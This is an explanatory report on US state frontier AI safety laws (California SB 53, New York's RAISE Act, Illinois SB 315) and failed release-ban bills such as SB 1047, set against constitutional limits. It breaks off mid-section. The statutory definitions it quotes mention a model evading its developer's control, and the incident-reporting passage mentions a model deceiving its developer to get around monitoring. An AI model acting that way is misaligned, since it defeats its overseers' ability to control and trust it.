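# Can US States Require AI Developers to Demonstrate Safety Before Releasing Frontier Models?

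## What states are trying to require, and where their power comes from

Frontier AI models are the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. Most US rules written specifically for their developers come from the states. California enacted the first such statute in September 2025, New York finalized its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed in July. All three rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Some lawmakers want to go further and keep a model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe. Whether a state may do that depends on how it words the requirement and on limits in the federal Constitution.

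### Frontier models and the meanings of release

The state laws define frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), counting both the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning. The full text is in AGORA's public database of AI laws, under *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois also use the 10^26 threshold. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including their affiliates' revenue.

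Computing power is only a proxy for danger. It is convenient because developers can estimate it before training begins, but a model trained with less of it may be just as dangerous. California's legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and foreign rules from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points out that the European Union uses a lower threshold and lets regulators designate smaller models directly.

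The statutes also cover a narrow set of risks. All three define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring decisions and a chatbot's harm to a single teenager fall outside this definition, so a developer could satisfy a safety requirement based on it without mentioning either.

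A developer can put a model into use in several ways, which differ in how much control it keeps. It can launch a public product, such as a chatbot, or sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. In both cases the model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents, so the developer can restrict it or switch it off. The developer can also publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and alter a copy, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Finally, a developer can use a model internally without releasing it, for instance to write code or help build the next model.

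The statutes use the term "deploy", which means making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This covers products, APIs and downloadable weights. It also covers a launch to a few chosen customers, because the definition sets no minimum number of third parties. Sharing a model mainly so that someone else can develop or evaluate it does not count, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds research to the exception. Without the exception for evaluation, giving a model to an outside tester before release would itself count as deploying it.

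SB 53's definition of "deploy" also excludes internal use, which the law covers separately. A large developer's safety plan must cover extensive internal use, and the developer must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from that use. A new release rule that borrows the definition of "deploy" and adds nothing else will not cover internal use.

Updates raise a similar problem because developers revise their models constantly. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version but leaves it to each large developer to describe in its plan how it decides what is substantial. That is tolerable when a substantial modification only requires a report. If it halted the release, there would probably be a lot of litigation over what the phrase means.

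### Why lawmakers want evidence before release

American law usually deals with a dangerous product after it has harmed someone. The victim sues, and the prospect of paying damages makes other manufacturers more careful. That deterrent is weak for the harms these statutes cover. A developer enters the top tier at $500 million in annual revenue, while the property damage that defines a catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion, or two years of revenue for a company at that threshold. A company cannot pay more than it has, so damages beyond that amount do little to make it more careful. Victims may also never learn that a model helped cause their injury, because the best evidence is in the developer's records. And if the model's weights have been published, the developer cannot reach the copies to fix the problem after an accident.

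Developers test their models, and the major ones already publish safety plans voluntarily. But California's legislature found that not all developers report consistently or fully enough to protect the public. That finding supports a duty to report more strongly than a power to stop a release, and SB 53 contains no such power.

Federal officials have also considered holding back releases. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, then said the administration was studying a process for such models so that "they're released in the wild after they've been proven safe." CSIS reports that the June executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access.

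States have decent reasons to hesitate before requiring developers to demonstrate safety ahead of release. A developer usually knows far more about its model than any state official, which favors letting the developer decide and holding it responsible later. Tests before release can miss problems that millions of users will find, and delaying a release withholds its benefits as well as its risks. AEI argues that mandated transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In *Federalism & Algorithms*, a law review article on the division of power over AI, Rubenstein describes a dilemma of timing, in which a government that regulates too early may squander the benefits, but if it waits too long, it may face harms it can no longer put right.

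### Five levels of requirement

Proposals that claim to make developers "demonstrate safety" can require very different things. It helps to rank them by how much control over the release decision they take away from the developer.

1. A disclosure duty obliges the developer to publish or file information about the model and its risks. SB 53, for example, requires a large frontier developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments no later than the moment it deploys a new model.
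2. A plan duty obliges the developer to write, publish and follow its own safety plan. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own plan faces a civil penalty.
3. An audit duty brings in an independent body to check the developer's compliance, as Illinois's SB 315 will do every year from 2028.
4. A release standard forbids the release of a model that fails a stated test of risk, although no official approves the release in advance. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
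5. Prior approval keeps the model off the market until the state or its licensed agent agrees. The nearest recent example is federal: senators were negotiating a draft in September 2026 that would give Washington the power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A law at any of these levels can require a pre-release safety demonstration, meaning evidence about a model's risks that the developer must produce before release. The levels differ in what happens when the evidence is bad. If the law requires only disclosure, a developer could publish an alarming test result and release the model the same day. If the law requires the developer to follow its own plan, bad evidence prevents release only when the plan requires that, and the developer wrote the plan and may revise it.

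An audit requirement makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework. Before Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the law firm Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks, and that the Illinois audits would provide one. But auditors check whether a company did what it promised and what the statute requires, so a company that faithfully followed a lax framework could pass.

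The largest step is from the third level to the fourth, where the legislature sets its own limit. Even then, the developer first decides whether its model meets the limit, releases it if it thinks so, and must defend that decision if the state's lawyers disagree. Under prior approval, the government decides before release, just as a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. A power to block, such as the one in the Senate draft, ranks slightly below prior approval if a developer may release its model when the government does not respond.

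The filing requirement in New York's act belongs with the disclosure duties, although its wording makes it look like a stricter licensing requirement. The act forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement must identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people. The act does not make filing depend on any finding that the model is safe.

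### The power to regulate and its limits

States do not need permission from Congress to pass safety laws. Their authority comes from the police power, which is a state's general authority to protect its residents' health, safety and welfare. The states kept this broad power under the Constitution, which gives the federal government only the powers it lists. Rubenstein concludes that most AI regulation will fall comfortably within the police power.

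The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes valid federal law prevail over conflicting state law, a result called preemption. Rubenstein stresses that the absence of federal law cannot preempt state law.

The Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have derived from it a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or unduly burdening it, even where Congress has not acted. Under one part of that rule, Pike balancing, courts strike down a law that does not discriminate if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits.

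The First Amendment forbids federal and state governments to abridge the freedom of speech. It restricts laws that compel speech as well as laws that suppress it. It is relevant to AI safety laws because disclosure requirements compel companies to publish statements, and because developers argue that what a model writes is protected expression.

The AI company xAI raised the last two objections together when it sued in April 2026 over a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination. It claimed that the law would force it to alter its chatbot's expression and that the law regulated conduct far outside Colorado, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). A developer challenging a release condition would very likely raise both.

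Catastrophic risk also fits a little awkwardly with the idea of local protection. An engineered disease would not stop at Illinois's border, which gives the state a strong interest in preventing one but is equally a reason to want a national rule. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, seems to accept both arguments. He plans to reintroduce a bill that would make AI companies publish safety protocols, but he told a Washington panel in December that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

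### The position in December 2026

No federal statute yet governs the safety of frontier models, and Congress has not barred the states from regulating them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, reads the vote as a clear rejection of the ban. The main attempts to override state laws since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported on November 29. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still being revised at the start of December, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expect that the states may move faster than Congress.

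The courts have so far dealt with other kinds of AI law. Colorado replaced its discrimination statute before any judge ruled on xAI's claims. In September a federal court in Minnesota refused to suspend a ban on software that makes fake nude images, but mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The nearest appellate case concerns a California law that makes AI companies disclose information about their training data. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that at argument on November 18 the Ninth Circuit judges seemed skeptical of xAI's challenge and cited earlier decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. A win for California would help defend the lowest level of the scale, but it would matter much less for the top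 two, because a duty to disclose does not keep anything off the market.

States have enacted the first three levels, but only the first two are in force anywhere. California's disclosure and plan duties already apply. New York's begin on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). Illinois's law takes effect the same day, but its plan and audit duties don't start until 2028. None of the three statutes contains a release standard, no state requires prior approval, and no court has ruled on a frontier safety statute.

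## Bills that would have made proof of safety a condition of release

California's legislature passed a release standard in 2024 and New York's passed one in 2025, but Governor Newsom vetoed the California bill and Governor Kathy Hochul had New York's replaced. An earlier draft of the California bill would have gone further and required prior approval. Anyone drafting a bill at the top two levels should probably start from these texts, because critics have already found many of their mistakes.

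### What SB 1047 required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that both houses passed and sent to the governor, reproduced in LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. Fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data) could also create a covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds, but it could not have changed the dollar amounts.

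The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. A final clause covered other grave harms of comparable severity, which would have left developers unsure what to test for. The statutes that states later enacted have no such open-ended clause.

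Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse, build the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

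After training the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a critical harm. The developer would also have had to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The bill would have barred developers from making a model available for commercial or public use "if there is an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

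The same ban covered the developer's own use of the model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would have had to meet the standard before using an unreleased model to write its software.

Most of the paperwork would have come after release. A senior officer would have had to send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance, including the outcome of the risk assessment, within 30 days of release. The developer would also have had to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026 and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

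This timing made the ban hard to enforce in advance. The attorney general could seek a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation, and up to 30 percent for a later one. For a model at the $100 million threshold, those limits come to $10 million and $30 million. But the penalty applied only if the violation caused death, injury, theft or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer might have owed nothing for releasing an unreasonably risky model if none of these occurred.

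The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction, but only after learning of the danger, and the developer's statement could have arrived a month after the release. An employee might have reported the danger sooner, since the bill protected whistleblowers. Still, for the state to stop a release before anyone is hurt, the developer has to file its evidence beforehand.

### How the California text changed

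The bill was stricter in some respects in June 2024, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it and proposed amendments in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). More amendments followed in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains them from the point of view of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three co-sponsors.

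| Feature | June 2024 committee version | Enrolled version |
|---|---|---|
| Duty behind the safety protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce a model that poses an unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
| Specific tests | Developer names them before training | Developer records them before release |
| Outside check | Accredited auditor's certificate before release, from 2028 | Annual audit, from 2026 |
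| State body | New Frontier Model Division | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a supervisory board |
| Largest penalty for a first violation | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labor | 10% of the training compute cost, and only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The biggest change to the bill was the removal of the auditor's certificate. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a covered model. The committee insisted that the bill created no "state-sponsored licensing regime", but this requirement was prior approval by a licensed agent. The enrolled text has only the annual audit, so that version belongs one level down, with the release standards.

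The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" mattered less than it might seem. Reasonable assurance concerns the result, so a developer could fail to provide it however hard it tried, while reasonable care concerns the developer's conduct. Calvin describes reasonable care as what a reasonable person would have done in the developer's situation, the usual standard in injury lawsuits. The enrolled bill listed factors for judging it, such as the rigor of the developer's investigation and how its protocol compared with its rivals'.

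The bill's release ban itself did not mention care, so a developer that tested diligently but misjudged the risk could still have violated it. The bill also set no probability or test score at which a risk became unreasonable, so a court would have had to decide that with little guidance.

The committee's analysis also lists drafting errors in the bill. The bill originally exempted any model whose developer could give reasonable assurance that it lacked hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to determine this before training the model. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a "perpetual catch-22", since nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee removed the exemption.

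The original ban required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. After consulting Merriam-Webster, the committee concluded that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best, and replaced the wording with a plain prohibition. The committee also closed a loophole for "derivative" models that would have let a developer escape most of the duties by copying its own model onto different hardware.

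Another problem was what to compare the model with. The original bill counted a harm only if it would have been significantly harder to cause without the model. The committee worried that this would exclude a stabbing spree by a robot, because the robot's maker could have used a knife instead. The replacement excluded only harms from publicly accessible information, and the August amendments narrowed this exclusion to information that an ordinary person could reasonably find. In Calvin's example, a model synthesizes obscure virology papers into a way of making a bioweapon, and the resulting harm would still count as a critical harm.

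Fine-tuning was a harder problem. Under the June version of the bill, a developer stayed responsible for altered copies of its model until someone else had used 3 × 10^25 computing operations to alter them. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety for all alterations below that threshold. It cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). According to leaked figures, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore cannot show that every altered copy will be safe. A workable rule would have to specify which alterations the developer's tests must cover.

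### The veto and the sponsors' reply

The Senate first passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly then passed an amended version 49 to 15, according to *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. The Senate approved the final text 29 to 9, according to the office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, cites a TechCrunch report that many of the amendments followed suggestions from the AI developer Anthropic, which then gave the bill cautious support.

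In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill, by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of large systems. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

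He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He raised no constitutional objection and never mentioned the release ban.

Wiener replied that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and had not offered these criticisms while there was time to amend it. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill lacked an empirical basis, given the researchers who had helped write it. He added that the developers' voluntary commitments were unenforceable. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action, another co-sponsor, blamed the veto on the influence of a wealthy industry.

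Newsom's first objection is hard to accept as his main reason for the veto, because a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold and is no more tailored to where a model is used. The two bills differ much more in what they require. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) says that, for safety plans, the newer bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". SB 53 also followed a report from a working group that Newsom had convened after the veto, so it met his demand for more evidence.

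By July 2025, Wiener had retreated far from SB 1047. If releasing a model would pose a catastrophic risk, that month's draft of SB 53 would have required the developer to publish its reasons for releasing it anyway. SB 1047 would probably have blocked the release in a comparable case.

### New York's RAISE Act as first passed

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, while SB 53 was still pending in California. A State Senate draft printed on June 3 prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm." *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Willkie, confirms that the version that passed kept this ban.

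MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that late amendments removed two of the bill's four main requirements, the annual independent audit and the protection for employees who reported dangers. The release standard remained, but the bill no longer protected the insiders who might have alerted the state to a violation.

The bill was simpler than SB 1047 and had no shutdown requirement. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused or materially enabled by the developer's model. The harm had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a crime that the model committed by itself. The June 3 draft had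 covered crimes committed with "limited" human intervention, but the Assembly's identical version of the final bill, also published by the New York State Senate, covered only those with "no meaningful human intervention".

The June 3 draft also held a developer responsible for harm inflicted by someone misusing its model only if the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. This is easier to apply than a rule that holds a developer responsible for any harm involving its model, though someone would still have to estimate how much the model contributed.

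Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) lists the ban under "strict liability", which means responsibility that does not depend on fault. The label is partly right, because a developer could break the ban in good faith. But the ban applied only if the risk was unreasonable, and judging that would usually mean weighing the danger against the model's benefits and the available safeguards. The June 3 draft set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. These match SB 1047's limits for a model at that bill's $100 million threshold, but New York's penalties did not depend on anyone having been harmed.

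The AI Alliance Association, which represents developers, argued that developers cannot foresee every harmful use and that companies would probably withhold advanced models from New York, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The point about foresight is fair, but the bill banned release only when a model posed an unreasonable risk of very large harms, so developers did not have to predict every misuse. Whether companies would withhold models is harder to judge, because no state has tried a release ban.

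Supporters saw the ban as the bill's main advantage over SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the ban would give the public recourse against companies that failed to protect them. The group also wanted agencies to have the power to set formal safety standards, at least under a federal law. Such standards could have supplied the detail that both state bills lacked.

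Hochul signed the act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to replace the release standard. She complained in her memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, so the original standard was on the statute book for about three months.

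The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the whole article, including the ban, rather than making the ban more specific, and substituted an article based largely on SB 53. A large developer must now explain how it handles "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but no provision forbids it from deploying after an unfavorable review. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, a tenth of those in the June 3 draft. The idea of due care now appears only in the legislative findings, which impose no duty.

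Hochul's complaint was partly justified, because an engineer cannot tell from the phrase "unreasonable risk" which test result should stop a release. A legislature could address it by naming the capabilities that developers must test for and the safeguards required for each, or by directing an agency to do so. New York instead dropped the standard.

### California's initiative 25-0034

A proposed ballot measure in California was stricter than either bill. According to *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026), it would create a California AI Safety Commission of seven appointed members, with authority over large companies that do substantial AI research in the state. The commission would choose which companies to regulate partly by what their systems can do, which would avoid some of the problems with computing thresholds.

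Each company would submit plans for protecting the public from safety risks, loss of human control and worker displacement. The commission would review the plans and issue, modify or revoke an annual certification, based on the best practices it had identified. A company would also have to notify the commission before expanding its AI's capabilities, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances.

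Certification applies to the company and its plans, so a certified company could still build a dangerous model during the year. The commission could also delay a particular step, which could include a major upgrade that no one would call a new release. But if a company may go ahead unless the commission intervenes, the power to delay is closer to a veto than to full prior approval.

Under the measure, fines for some violations could reach 20 percent of a company's California revenue. Executives could owe up to $1 million for each knowing violation, and willful misconduct could bring two to six years in prison. The Analyst estimated that the measure would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year, which the companies would generally cover, and warned that the figure depended partly on how much of it the courts upheld.

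The initiative has not become law. The Analyst's review is dated January 20, 2026, but in California that review comes before a measure's backers can collect signatures, so it does not show that the initiative qualified for the ballot. The initiative is therefore useful as an example of how to design a prior approval requirement, but it cannot show how voters would respond to one.

### Utah's milder bill

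Doug Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah would have imposed only disclosure and plan duties, much like SB 53, and set no condition on release. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, and also a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors could foreseeably reach and that had at least 1 million monthly users. They would have had to report safety incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers would have gained a right to sue.

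On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill and considered it "unfixable", The Next Web reported. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. The sequence suggests that the letter helped to defeat the bill, although senators may have had other reasons. Fiefia still won his primary in June, beating a sitting state senator with 69.5 percent of the vote.

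### What defeated them

Legal doubts played little visible part in these defeats. Newsom did not say that SB 1047 was unconstitutional, and Hochul's stated complaint was about drafting. SB 1047 also had a clause saying it would not apply where federal law preempted it. A drafter can therefore learn almost nothing from these defeats about how a court would treat a release standard.

Industry groups opposed the bills in both California and New York, and Olle may be right that their opposition decided the veto of SB 1047 in California. But the legislature passed that bill by wide margins even though the state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups fought it. The opponents had more success with the governors. Hochul's stated reason was vagueness, the one obstacle that better drafting could have removed. Federal pressure is the most likely explanation for the outcome in Utah. President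 Trump also signed an executive order against state AI laws in the month that Hochul signed the RAISE Act, but her stated reason was unrelated to it.

CSIS compared bills up to June 2026 and concluded that the most pro-regulatory ones "failed to gain traction", while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The outcomes mostly fit this conclusion, as no state has a standard that models must meet before release, and none of the newer bills that CSIS examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York requires a shutdown capability. Experts told CSIS that even staunch European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time.

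Two legislatures passed these provisions, however, so "failed to gain traction" is too strong. Illinois is also a partial exception, because it kept the mandatory third-party checks that lawmakers removed from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before final passage. Utah is an exception in the other direction, since a bill that mirrored industry practice still failed there. With so few bills, a different governor in one state could have changed the pattern.

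Similarity to industry practice also does not fully distinguish the bills that became law from those that failed. The California committee had pointed out that SB 1047's risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. But developers had not already accepted a limit written by the state, which a court could enforce if it disagreed with their judgment. CSIS observes that companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them make such decisions themselves. The bills that became law, including Illinois's, let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

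## What California, New York and Illinois now require before release

The three state laws specify what large frontier developers must write, publish and report, but let them decide whether to release a model.

Suppose a company that earned $2 billion in 2027 wants to release a new frontier model on March 1, 2028. By then, every duty in the three statutes will have taken effect.

### The three statutes side by side

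The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is the oldest of the three texts, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls the definitions that decide who must comply "materially identical".

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million in revenue the year before, with affiliates | Same | Same |
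| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed every two years | Disclosure statement, renewed every year |
| Due before release | Published safety framework | Same, but "in detail" | Same as California |
| Due at or before release | Transparency report with risk summaries | Same | Same, with summaries in machine-readable form |
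| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
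| Start date | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |

Illinois's damage figure is $1 billion, according to the enrolled text from the Illinois General Assembly. Some press reports wrongly give it as $1 million. In all three states, a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

Under the revenue test, a new company could raise billions from investors and train one of the world's most capable models, but escape the heavier duties because its revenue is still low. New York originally identified large developers by their spending on computing power, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's revenue threshold. A drafter could avoid this gap by covering any developer that meets either the spending or the revenue threshold.

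Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists Illinois's registration and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027. The statute sets no later date for transparency or incident reports, so these arguably begin in 2027 too. But the risk summaries in a transparency report describe assessments made under the developer's framework, and developers don't need an Illinois framework until 2028.

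CSIS lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts that would also require developers to publish safety frameworks. Three states may be enough to set national practice, since the GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as companies did with the European Union's data protection law. The company in the example would then prepare for New York's reporting deadlines and Illinois's audit from the start.

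### The weeks before release

The company must publish a framework on its website well before March. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, and how it reviews both before deciding to deploy. It must also explain how the company uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased model weights from theft and responds to incidents.

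California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" these topics, while New York requires a detailed description of how it "handles" them. New York's wording gives a regulator more reason to reject a vague description, but it doesn't specify what the company's thresholds should be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read SB 53 as requiring developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a company could probably comply by stating that it uses no outside evaluators.

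The company must also register in New York and Illinois and pay its share of each state's cost of running the law. Each state can charge it $1,000 for every day it operates a model there without a current disclosure statement. The New York agency is a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's text allows this office to add reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks directly, but does not expressly allow it to forbid a release.

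By this stage the company's own engineers are probably using the model. All three states require a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months. California lets the developer choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement. The summaries are confidential and may arrive too late to affect a release. If the company sent summaries on January 15 and April 15, the state might not learn of a problem found in February until April 15, six weeks after the model went on sale.

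An employee could alert the state sooner. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. New York's final act has no such protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Employees there would have to rely on other laws.

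### Release day

Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. The basic version contains little about safety. It lists the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, say how far outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else it did to follow its framework. It can put this in its system card, the document developers commonly publish on a new model's tests and limitations. It may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it can without revealing what they protect, and keep the full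 text for five years.

Because of the words "or concurrently with", the company can publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, so officials and engineers at rival companies have no time to read the report and object before release. A legislature could fix this by requiring the report some weeks earlier, without setting a standard that the model must meet before release.

Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic report and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clauses in all three statutes name only large frontier developers, so an attorney general could not use those clauses to fine a smaller one.

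### Incidents and audits after release

The duty to report incidents covers unreleased models too. A critical safety incident means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them without authorization, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or bodily injury;
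- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. Illinois's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, and New York's reporting period can start the same way, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its internal inquiry. Each statute also lets a developer rely on an equivalent federal reporting rule if the state designates one. Illinois would accept such a rule in place of its whole act only if the rule also required comparable independent audits.

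Illinois's main addition is a yearly outside audit. Large developers must hire an auditor with experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises or take limited notes.

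The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the framework and transparency duties, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Lawmakers amended the bill to specify the auditor's qualifications and the contents of the audit after Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others raised concerns, the radio station Rewind 93.5 reported. They also ruled out private lawsuits.

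The audit follows a calendar schedule, regardless of when a company releases a model. The company in the example could release its model in March 2028 and hire its first auditor that autumn. If the auditor then found that the company had skipped a test it had promised, the finding would help the attorney general seek a penalty, but the model would already have been released.

### How a broken promise becomes punishable

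All three statutes require a large developer to "comply with" the framework it has written and penalize it for failing to, but the developer chooses how much risk to accept. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has a section on determining which risks are acceptable.

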